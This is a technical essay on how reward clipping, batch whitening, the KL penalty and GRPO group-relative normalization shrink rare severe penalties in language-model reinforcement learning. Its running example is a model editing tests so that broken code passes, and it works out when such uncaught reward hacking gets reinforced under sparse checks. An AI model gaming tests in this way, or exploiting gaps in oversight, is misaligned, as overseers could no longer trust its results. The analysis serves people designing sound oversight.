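# Reward clipping, whitening and group-relative normalization in language-model training, and what they do to rare severe penalties

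## How a judgment becomes a training update, and why an overseer might want a severe penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its responses. The model writes a response to a prompt, a person or an automatic judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Developers now use closely related training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

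Training code often changes a raw score before the algorithm uses it. It may replace any score outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range (reward clipping), divide scores by the standard deviation of a batch (whitening), or measure each score against those of other responses to the same prompt (group-relative normalization). These are mostly routine adjustments when scores are of typical size. They become a problem when an overseer (the person, model or strict checker that delivers the judgment) wants one score to stand far apart from the rest, for example because the model did something catastrophic and the penalty should outweigh hundreds of ordinary rewards.

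### From a prompt to a gradient step

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Suppose a prompt asks the model to fix a program that fails its tests. One response fixes the program, and another edits the tests so that the broken program passes. The second response is a violation, which the overseer would punish if it checked the response but will reward if it looks only at the test results.

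In the classic recipe the score comes from a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how to build one. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a network of 6 billion parameters to reproduce the rankings. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2:

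P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 2 for response 1 predicts that it wins 88% of the time, and a lead of 7 predicts 99.9%.

The score then has to change the language model, which the literature calls the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, builds its account of the algorithms on one expression, the policy gradient:

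change in θ ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. A positive advantage A moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way, making y less likely. The magnitude of A scales the size of the update.

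In its simplest form, the advantage is the score minus a baseline, A = r − b, where b estimates what the model usually earns on that prompt. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so shifting every score by the same amount has no effect on average. Without a baseline, if a model's responses all scored between 90 and 100, training would push up the probability of every response it sampled, good or bad, and the model would learn only from the small differences between those pushes.

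The bare policy gradient carries the full size of a penalty into the update. If the honest repair scores 0, the tampered tests score 1 and the baseline is 0.2, an uncaught violation has an advantage of +0.8. If the overseer catches the violation and scores it −1,000, the advantage is −1,000.2, which multiplies the gradient by about 1,250 times as much, in the opposite direction.

Few pipelines use the bare version. RLHF became established with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses and needs a brake to stop the later steps from going too far. Without a constraint, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, maximizing the underlying objective would produce an excessively large update. PPO therefore maximizes

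min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the probability of the response under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model generated it, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. (For language models the code computes this token by token.) Take a caught violation, with a negative advantage. Once its probability has fallen below 1 − ε times the old value, the expression goes flat and that batch pushes it down no further. The clip in this formula limits a ratio of probabilities. Reward clipping limits the score itself, and a pipeline can have either without the other. PPO also trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses its predictions as the baseline.

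The last ingredient is the KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began:

adjusted score = r − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used β = 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models, which are harder to exploit. Lambert notes that many adaptations of RLHF code for training reasoning models turn the penalty off entirely.

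### Why training code rescales scores

The first reason is that the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding 50 to every score leaves each predicted preference the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT researchers set it by shifting their reward model until responses written by labelers averaged 0. Earlier, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short video clips, and normalized the learned rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. They called this a typical preprocessing step and said it was particularly appropriate because the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined".

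In theory the formula fixes the scale, since a gap of 2 means 88% agreement. But the gap measures how consistently people prefer one response, not how much worse the other one is. If every labeler rejects a response with a glaring spelling mistake, and every labeler also rejects a response that would wipe the user's disk, the two sets of labels are identical. When labels are unanimous, the training loss also keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on when training stopped and how strongly the researchers regularized the model. Christiano and colleagues limit this by assuming that a human answers at random 10% of the time, so even an enormous gap predicts only 95% agreement.

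Developers have tried to restore information about severity. Lambert recounts that for Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the reward model's loss, so that two responses with a large difference in rated quality had to end up further apart in score. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns, and the common practice is still to reduce each comparison to a winner and a loser. A reward model trained that way holds little information about severity, so rescaling its output loses little. Rescaling loses more when a strict checker gives −1,000 on purpose, because the size of that penalty is meant to show how severe the failure was.

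The scale of the scores also affects stability. The advantage multiplies the gradient, so in the bare policy gradient, scores ten times larger produce steps ten times larger, and a learning rate that suited the old scores may be far too high for the new ones. The scale can shift during a run if the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy, as it did for Christiano and colleagues. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports renormalizing the reward model every 100,000 steps to a standard deviation of 0.05, a value found by trial, and warns that deep reinforcement learning is "very sensitive to the reward scale".

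Results with language models are less alarming. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that PPO training went much the same whether or not rewards were divided by a running standard deviation, although the paper still recommends controlling instability at the level of the reward. The PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* were also quite robust to reward models with very different output ranges. But neither result is strong evidence about the effect of an isolated catastrophe score. A reward model with a wider range stretches all the scores in a batch roughly together, whereas a single −1,000 among scores near 1 lets one response dominate the update. Clipping that score is sensible, since it may come from an error in the reward model and an engineer can't tell from the number alone.

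### The case for a rare check and a heavy penalty

An overseer might want a severe penalty mainly because checking takes a lot of time. Christiano and colleagues thought it impractical to use human feedback directly as the reward, and their human raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. An overseer that must read a long piece of code closely to notice tampered tests has a similar problem. If it can inspect only one response in a thousand, it needs some way to make up for the inspections it misses, and a severe penalty is one.

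Economists have studied this problem in law enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offense against the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction times the size of the penalty. Police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. If offenders respond only to the expected punishment, the state can save on enforcement and keep deterrence constant by lowering the probability of conviction towards zero and raising the fine to match.

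The same reasoning carries over to training with one adjustment. Let p be the probability that the overseer checks a response, g the gain in score from an uncaught violation compared with an honest response, and F the severity, meaning the size of the penalty for a caught one. An honest response scores 0. A violation scores g with probability 1 − p and −F with probability p, so it loses out on average when

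pF > (1 − p)g

Becker's offender keeps the gain even when convicted, which gives the slightly stricter condition pF > g. In training, the penalty normally replaces the score the violation would have earned, which is why the gain is multiplied by 1 − p. For small p the two conditions are nearly the same.

The condition also determines whether training makes violations more or less common. If the model currently violates on a share q of its attempts at a prompt, its average score on that prompt is q times the expected score of a violation. The expected advantage of a violation is its expected score minus that average, which equals (1 − q)[(1 − p)g − pF]. For any q below 1, its sign is the sign of the bracket. The bracket is zero at the break-even checking rate, p = g / (g + F). Below that rate, violations become more common on average.

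With g = 1, the overseer must check half of all responses if F = 1, but only one in 1,001 if F = 1,000. Making the penalty a thousand times as severe therefore reduces the number of checks by a factor of about 500.

Becker doubted that real offenders respond only to the product of a punishment's probability and size. State-level data on seven felonies suggested that the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the size of the punishment did, which in Becker's framework implies that offenders like risk. Policy-gradient training is risk-neutral because it optimizes expected reward, in which a one-in-a-thousand loss of 1,000 has the same weight as a certain loss of 1. In theory, Becker's argument therefore fits a language model in training almost ideally.

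Training falls short of this ideal for two reasons. First, a policy gradient responds only to penalties that the overseer has actually delivered, whereas a person can be deterred by a fine that nobody has yet paid. At a checking rate of one in 1,001, a run with 500 violations has a 61% chance of containing no catch, in which case F has no effect on training. Second, a larger F makes the rewards noisier. At the break-even rate, the variance of a violation's score is gF, so it rises from 1 to 1,000 as F does. The overseer saves on checks by making penalties rarer and more extreme, but engineers rescale rewards like these to reduce their variance.

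Fines in law enforcement also have a hard limit, because offenders cannot pay more than they have. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is their entire wealth, and that poorer offenders are still not deterred enough when checks are rare. In the training example, deterring an offender with only 10 to lose would require checking one violation in 11, however large the statutory fine.

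A language model has no wealth to limit the penalty F, so any ceiling on F has to come from the training procedure. That procedure can preserve a penalty in one respect and lose it in another. The sign of the advantage determines whether a caught violation becomes less likely, and −1 works as well as −1,000 for that purpose. The penalty's size relative to other signals determines whether one catch outweighs the thousand or so uncaught violations that training has rewarded, most of them in other batches. The absolute effect is how far the parameters move. Multiplying every score in a run by ten leaves the ratios unchanged but makes each step of the bare policy gradient ten times as long. Becker's bargain depends on relative size. An overseer can easily write −1,000 into its scoring rules, but the break-even rate falls to one in 1,001 only if the catch still weighs a thousand times as much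 as an uncaught violation when it reaches the parameters.

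## What clipping, batch whitening and the KL penalty do to one extreme score

Clipping, whitening and the KL penalty each change that weight differently. Their effects on a single score of −F among ordinary scores follow from the formulas alone. Numbers below without a named source are worked examples, not measurements from training runs.

### Clipping raw scores

Clipping at c replaces a score r with

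clip(r, −c, c) = max(−c, min(r, c))

A penalty larger than c therefore reaches the algorithm as c, and the break-even checking rate rises from g / (g + F) to

p = g / (g + c)

With g = 1, the overseer has to check 16.7% of responses if c = 5 and 9.1% if c = 10, compared with 0.1% for an unclipped penalty of 1,000. The clip caps the penalty in the same way that an offender's limited wealth caps a fine.

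Only the ratio c/g, the clip limit divided by the gain from a violation, matters, so the overseer may be able to get around the limit by shrinking the ordinary rewards. If a violation then gains 0.005 instead of 1, a clip at 5 again leaves a ratio of 1,000 to 1. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller rewards, but the engineer also has to shrink the KL penalty in proportion, and a later whitening step would undo most of the improvement.

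The effect of a clip on raw scores also depends on where the reward model puts its zero. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's early work on summarization, lists the score ranges of reward models of three sizes. On validation data, the largest model's scores averaged 4.8, with a standard deviation of 1.9 and a minimum of −3.0. If those scores are roughly normal, a clip at ±5 would lower nearly half of them to 5 and leave the rest unchanged. Each of the three models' lowest scores was within about 4.6 standard deviations of its mean, so a score like −1,000 probably comes from a rule or a strict checker rather than a reward model of this kind.

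### The ceiling that whitening imposes

Whitening measures scores in standard deviations instead. If a batch of N scores has mean m and standard deviation σ, each score x becomes

z = (x − m) / σ

No standardized score can exceed √(N − 1) in size, whatever the raw scores were. This is Samuelson's inequality, after the economist Paul Samuelson, and the proof is short. Standardized scores add up to 0, and their squares add up to N. Single out one of them, z₁. The other N − 1 must add up to −z₁, and their squares add up to N − z₁². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of N − 1 numbers is at most N − 1 times the sum of their squares, so

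z₁² ≤ (N − 1)(N − z₁²)

Collecting the z₁² terms gives Nz₁² ≤ N(N − 1), hence |z₁| ≤ √(N − 1). |z₁| equals this bound when all the other scores are the same, as they could be in a batch with one catastrophic response. For N = 1,024, the bound is about 32.

If the other scores average 0 with standard deviation s, the penalty comes out at exactly

z₁ = −√(N − 1) × F / √(F² + Ns²)

so it stops growing once F is well above s√N. With N = 1,024 and s = 1:

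| Raw penalty F | Size after whitening | Factor by which gaps between the other scores shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 31.97 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 31.98 | 31,235 |

The last column shows how an extreme score affects the rest of the batch. Whitening divides every score by the same σ, and an extreme score inflates σ. At F = 1,000, two ordinary scores that were 1 point apart are 0.03 apart after whitening, so the model learns almost nothing from the other 1,023 responses.

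Within the batch, the penalty is still a thousand times as large as an ordinary gap. But most of the uncaught violations it has to outweigh are in other batches, where σ is about 1 and whitening barely shrinks their rewards. Suppose each batch of 1,024 contains one violation, which scores one standard deviation above the mean if the overseer misses it. The break-even checking rate p then satisfies (1 − p) × 1 = p × 32, which gives 3.0% even if F is infinite. Restoring the break-even rate of one check in 1,001 would take a batch of about a million responses.

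Each catch also has less effect when there are several in one batch. If k scores share the same extreme value, the same proof limits each to √((N − k)/k). Their combined size is at most √(k(N − k)), so the limit for four catches in a batch of 1,024 is only about twice the limit for one.

An engineer can combine clipping with whitening in either order. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* standardizes first and clips afterwards:

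clip( (r − m)/σ, −δ, δ )

The order of clipping and whitening makes little difference to the penalty itself but a large difference to the rest of the batch. With a limit of 5, a raw −1,000 ends up at −4.9 if the code clips first and at −5 if it whitens first. Clipping first leaves σ at 1.01, so the other scores barely change. If the code whitens first, the −1,000 raises σ to 31 before it is clipped, so the batch loses most of its ordinary signal as well as most of the penalty. A tight limit also makes violations harder to deter. At δ = 0.3, one of the settings in that paper, a caught violation is clipped to −0.3, and an uncaught one that scores a standard deviation above average is clipped to 0.3. If honest responses sit at the mean, the overseer would have to check half of all responses to cancel the average advantage of a violation.

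### Responses or tokens

The ceiling depends on whether the code whitens one score per response or one reward per token. In PPO for language models, every token's reward includes a small KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues train on batches of 512 responses of up to 53 tokens. Whitening one score per response would give N = 512 and a ceiling of 22.6, while whitening token rewards gives N = 27,136 and a ceiling of 165 if every response is full length.

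The higher ceiling adds little to the extreme score's relative weight, because whitening over tokens also enlarges ordinary scores. Nearly all token rewards are close to zero, so their standard deviation is much smaller than that of the scores. If the scores average 0 and the KL penalties are negligible, it is smaller by a factor of √53, and whitening turns an ordinary score of one standard deviation in another batch into 7.3. The extreme score, at 165, is still 22.6 times as large. That ratio depends on the number of responses, and splitting them into tokens doesn't change it.

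Some training code copies one number to every token of a response before whitening. The open training library verl does this in a variant of REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient algorithm without a value function. In a batch of N tokens, a caught response of k tokens then contributes k extreme entries, each with a maximum magnitude of √((N − k)/k) after whitening. If all responses have the same length, this equals the ceiling for whole responses. If lengths differ, the ceiling is lower for longer responses. In a batch of 512,000 tokens, each token of a caught 50-token response can reach −101, while each token of a caught 5,000-token response can reach only −10.

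### The whiten function and its raw mean

Huang and colleagues print the whitening function, `whiten`, that OpenAI used in 2019. It calculates the mean m and variance v of all its input values, then computes (x − m)/√(v + 10⁻⁸) for each value x, where the constant prevents division by zero. The output has mean zero unless `shift_mean=False`, in which case the function adds m back to every entry. The paper's prose describes these settings the other way round, but the code is unambiguous. OpenAI's program uses `shift_mean=False` for rewards and `shift_mean=True` for advantages.

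With `shift_mean=False`, the function subtracts the mean m, divides by σ, and then adds m back, so the mean stays the same. Dividing by σ alone would make the mean m/σ. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* runs the function on nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0. The mean stays at 1.6, but the range widens to 0.05 to 3.15.

Replacing the 1.2 with −1,000 lowers the mean to −109.6, and the function returns −112.5 for the extreme reward and −109.3 for each of the other eight. These values exceed the limit of √8, or 2.8, that Samuelson's inequality places on the size of standardized values, but their distances from the mean stay within it. The extreme reward is 2.8 below the mean, and the others are 0.35 above. The rest of the penalty lowers all nine rewards equally, so it doesn't help single out the violation.

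PPO calculates advantages from these rewards. The second call to `whiten`, with `shift_mean=True`, then subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, so the √(N − 1) limit applies again to the advantages that multiply the gradient.

A very large penalty can make the caught response stand out less than a smaller one would. In the summarization batch, F = 1,000,000 adds −37 to the reward for every token of every response. If the value function doesn't anticipate this and PPO adds up all later rewards without discounting, tokens near the start of a response accumulate a far larger negative total than tokens near the end. These differences have a standard deviation of about 560, while the whitened penalty sets the caught response apart by only 165. After the second whitening, the caught response stands out by 0.3 standard deviations, compared with more than 20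 for a penalty of 1,000.

### Fixed and running statistics

The ceiling comes from calculating σ on the same batch that contains the extreme score. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whitening from reward normalization with fixed statistics. In the fixed version, developers estimate a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀ from the initial policy before PPO begins, then keep them constant. A score of −F becomes −(F + μ₀)/σ₀, which has no upper limit in size. Every batch has the same divisor, so normalization changes only the length of the steps. A catch keeps its full weight against uncaught violations elsewhere, and the break-even rate stays at g / (g + F).

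According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's code used both methods. It first fitted a fixed gain and offset to the reward model, so that samples from the pretrained model scored 0 on average with variance 1, and later whitened the rewards. Whitening still imposes its ceiling despite the earlier scaling.

Whitening also affects the value function, which learns to predict whitened returns. An ordinary response worth +1 in one batch is worth +0.03 in a batch with a catastrophe, so the value function has to fit inconsistent targets. Liu and colleagues had a related problem when they wanted to guide text generation with a trained value function. They could not combine its predictions with raw rewards because they did not know the scale used in each batch, and they turned whitening off when they reproduced earlier training runs.

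Running statistics fall in between. If σ covers all scores since the start of the run, including the current one, Samuelson's inequality applies with N equal to that growing total. Among ordinary scores with a standard deviation of 1, a −1,000 becomes about −10 if it is the hundredth score and about −100 if it is the ten-thousandth, so a violation caught early counts for less than one caught late. Afterwards σ stays high for a while and shrinks later rewards too. This slows ordinary learning, but the penalty keeps much of its weight when later violations are caught. If violations are caught at a steady rate, σ eventually settles and works like a fixed statistic.

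If the code updates σ only after normalizing the current batch, the first severe penalty isn't shrunk by its own effect on σ. *Secrets of RLHF* recommends normalizing with historical statistics and then clipping, so the penalty's size is still limited.

### What the KL penalty does with a clipped score

The KL penalty shapes the policy that training is heading towards. For one prompt, the objective is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximize

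Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, gives a compact derivation of the solution. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β( log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. The same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic correctness check, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

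Dividing the formula for a violation v by the formula for an honest response h removes Z:

π*(v) / π*(h) = [ π_ref(v) / π_ref(h) ] × exp( (r(v) − r(h)) / β )

Clipping a severe penalty makes almost no practical difference when the overseer catches every violation. Suppose the clip turns the penalty into −5 and an honest response scores 0. With β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues use, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. An unclipped penalty of −1,000 would multiply them by exp(−20,000), but nobody could observe the difference.

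When checks are rare, r(v) is an average over checked and unchecked cases. With a checking rate of 1%, g = 1 and a clip at 5, the average is 0.99 − 0.05 = +0.94. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a violation by exp(18.8), about 150 million. Even if the reference model were a million times more likely to answer honestly than to commit the violation, the optimal policy would commit the violation roughly 150 times as often as it answered honestly. Without the clip, the average is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the optimal policy almost never commits the violation. Real runs stop well short of these optima, but training moves the policy in the same direction.

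An infinite penalty sets the probability of a violation to exactly zero at any checking rate above zero. Korbak and colleagues discuss a target distribution of this kind for a chatbot that must never swear. It rules out every sequence with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. If the penalty is clipped to a finite value, the probability of a violation is no longer exactly zero and again depends on how often the overseer checks.

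### Rescaling rewards also rescales the KL penalty

Subtracting a mean from the rewards for one prompt leaves π* unchanged, because the normalizing constant Z cancels the shift. Dividing the rewards by σ changes the exponent to r/(σβ), which gives the same optimum as raw rewards with a KL weight of βσ. In the batch of 1,024 with one score of −1,000, σ rises to 31, so β = 0.05 acts like 1.56. If every batch were like that one, an ordinary reward advantage of 1 point would multiply a response's odds by 1.9 instead of by exp(20), about 490 million. In practice σ jumps from batch to batch, and so does the balance between earning reward and staying close to the reference model.

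This assumes that the code adds the KL penalty after rescaling the score, as the recipe in *Secrets of RLHF* does. OpenAI's 2019 code adds the KL penalty first and whitens the sum. Whitening then divides both terms by the same σ, so the effective β stays the same. A catastrophe score still weakens the batch's ordinary rewards, but it weakens the pull towards the reference model by the same factor.

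OpenAI's code also adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target. This can compensate for a lasting change in scale but not for a single extreme batch. With the settings Hugging Face lists, and counting 512 steps for each update, β can change by only about 1% per update.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the two ends of the clip

The best theoretical argument for limiting rewards is that a policy can exploit errors in the reward while staying close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When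 the error causes the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model.

A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing a vastly overrated response. Suppose the reference model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t². A new policy that raises this probability to 10/t adds about 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.012 for t = 10,000 and about 0.00016 for t = 1,000,000. In this case the normalizing constant Z in the formula for π* is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

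Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If they are also independent of true utility, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β falls towards zero, though Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial inputs, but using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.

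Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem, but their proof requires only the upper tail to be heavy. A policy can raise its average reward by seeking out responses with mistakenly huge positive scores, but it can only avoid a response with a mistaken −1,000. The model may lose a harmless behaviour that way, but it doesn't gain unlimited reward. Clipping rewards at +5 with no lower limit would therefore remove the danger they describe and still leave a −1,000 at full size.

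## Why group-relative normalization ignores how severe a penalty is

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) whitens rewards over a much smaller set of scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, used it to train a model on mathematics without PPO's value function. The model writes a group of G responses to each question, and a response with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

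where the mean and the standard deviation σ cover only that group. Every token of the response gets the same advantage. GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss and keeps it out of the reward, so dividing by σ rescales the reward alone.

### The ceiling in one group

Samuelson's inequality applies to each group with N = G, so no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in absolute value. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G and lowers the limit slightly, to (G − 1)/√G.

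| Group size G | Ceiling, population standard deviation | Ceiling, sample standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 7.88 |

*DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64 responses per question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 and 16 as the conventional group sizes.

*DeepSeekMath* lists as an advantage of GRPO that it reinforces and penalizes responses "according to their varying magnitudes". This holds for graded scores within a group, because whitening preserves their relative distances, but it fails when one score is far from all the others. It fails completely in a group of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Rewards of 0 and −F become +1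 and −1 for every positive F.

Normalizing more scores together raises the ceiling on a standardized score but does little to make a severe penalty stand out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a paper on training agents with GRPO, points out that the ceiling depends on how many values the code normalizes together, which may not be the number of responses. *DeepSeekMath* has a variant that scores each reasoning step, standardizes all the step rewards in the group together, and gives each token the sum of the standardized rewards still to come. With 64 responses of ten steps each, the ceiling for one step is 25.3. But the opening tokens of an ordinary response now get the sum of ten standardized scores, which is typically about 3.2 in size if the scores are independent. The extreme step's score is about 8 times as large as that sum, roughly the same ratio as when the code normalizes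 one score per response.

### What one penalty does to the other responses

Take a group of eight in which three answers are wrong and score 0, four are right and score 1, and the overseer catches a violation and scores it −F. With the population standard deviation, the advantages are:

| F | Caught violation | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 | 1.44 |
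| 10 | −2.62 | +0.21 | +0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.376 | +0.379 | 0.003 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 changes the violation's advantage by only 0.03, because σ rises almost in proportion, from 3.5 to 331. The larger σ also shrinks the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers.

Once F exceeds 4, the group mean is negative and the wrong answers have positive advantages. Training then makes them more likely because another response to the same prompt was worse. Subtracting the mean causes this change of sign, while dividing by σ shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers. The centred advantage skips the division, so at F = 1,000 it would be +124.5 for the wrong answers and +125.5 for the right ones, still a gap of 1.

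A less severe violation can benefit in the same way. If six responses score 0, one scores −10 and one scores −1,000, the response that scored −10 gets an advantage of +0.35, barely below the +0.38 of the six harmless responses. If an overseer grades violations by severity, training on that prompt would reinforce the lesser violation.

Several papers from 2026 prove versions of this result. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, add an amount Δ to one reward in a group and follow the algebra. The mean moves by Δ/G and the variance becomes

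σ² + 2Δ(rⱼ − mean(r))/G + (G − 1)Δ²/G²

As Δ goes to minus infinity, the altered response's advantage tends to −√(G − 1), every other response's advantage tends to +1/√(G − 1), and the differences among the others vanish. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which a faulty scorer gives one response a positive reward M and all the others 0. Each of the others then gets an advantage of −1/√(G − 1), whatever the size of M. Shrinking the outlier's advantage after normalization leaves the other advantages unchanged, so a correction has to come before normalization.

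Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove the same limit for a severe penalty. They also point out that when checks are rare, catching one violation can raise the advantages of uncaught violations in the same group. If all eight responses violate and the overseer checks only one, the caught response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. These advantages sum to zero, and the group has no honest response to reinforce.

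Replacing the mean with a statistic that resists outliers, such as the median, doesn't solve the problem by itself. The paper by Li, Tian and colleagues proves that if the shared divisor stays bounded as an outlier grows, the outlier's advantage grows without limit, and that if the divisor grows enough to limit that advantage, the contrast among the other responses disappears. The paper treats unlimited advantage as a failure because it assumes that extreme rewards are errors. If an overseer intends a −1,000 penalty to count that heavily, a bounded divisor would be the right choice.

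### Rarity sets the size

The size of the advantage depends on how many responses in the group are violations. If m of the G responses score −F and the others tie at 0, each violator gets

A = −√((G − m)/m)

and F cancels out. In a group of eight, that is −2.65 for a lone violator, −1.73 each for two, −1 each for four and −0.38 each for seven. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the underlying reason: shifting all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the normalized advantages unchanged. Any scheme with two reward values therefore produces the same advantages, whether the values are 1 and 0 or 0 and −1,000.

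After GRPO normalizes the rewards in a group of eight responses to the same prompt, a lone violator scores 3.02 below the others. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, the wrong answers score 2 below the right ones. If an overseer scores an ordinary mistake 1 point below a right answer and a catastrophe 1,000 points below, GRPO therefore reduces the 1,000-to-1 ratio between the penalties to about 1.5 to 1.

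Normalization also enlarges trivial penalties to the same size. If seven responses tie and the eighth loses 0.01 for a formatting slip, the eighth still gets an advantage of −2.65. The *Dark Room* paper describes a case in agent training where every attempt at a task fails, so a small bonus for predicting the next observation determines the advantages. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found another case while training a model to recommend films, when they considered rewarding each title by the share of human respondents who had named it. If only one list in the group contains a title that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage whether 1 of 40 people named the title or all 40 did. They call this a worst case and report that such averaged rewards trained well in one setup, although an earlier run diverged.

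When all G responses violate and the overseer catches all of them, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such groups produce no gradient and that trainers either discard them or in effect ignore them. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in training runs. The policy loss stayed at zero on problems the model could never solve, and it dropped to zero on easy ones once accuracy reached 100%.

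If 95% of a model's attempts at a prompt are violations, a group of eight attempts will consist entirely of violations 66% of the time. In those groups, even an enormous penalty applied without error has no effect. Bay and Yearick calculate how often all the attempts in a group receive the same right-or-wrong grade. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, this happens in 44% of groups of eight.

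Adding artificial responses to a group whose rewards are all equal can restore the training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses all-correct groups to which the trainer adds k made-up responses with zero reward. The correct responses then get positive advantages that grow with k, though the paper finds that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. In an all-violation group, the trainer would need to add an honest response with a higher reward, so that the violations get negative advantages.

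### The difficulty weight

On most prompts the rewards only separate right answers from wrong ones. Let q be the share of responses in a group that fail, whether they are ordinary mistakes or caught violations. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, give the two possible advantages, which in this notation are

A(success) = √(q/(1 − q)) and A(failure) = −√((1 − q)/q)

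If one response in 64 fails, its advantage is −7.94, while each of the 63 successes gets +0.13. In a group split evenly between successes and failures, each failure gets −1. GRPO therefore amplifies a lone failure on an easy prompt, but by the same amount whether the failure is an arithmetic slip or a deleted disk.

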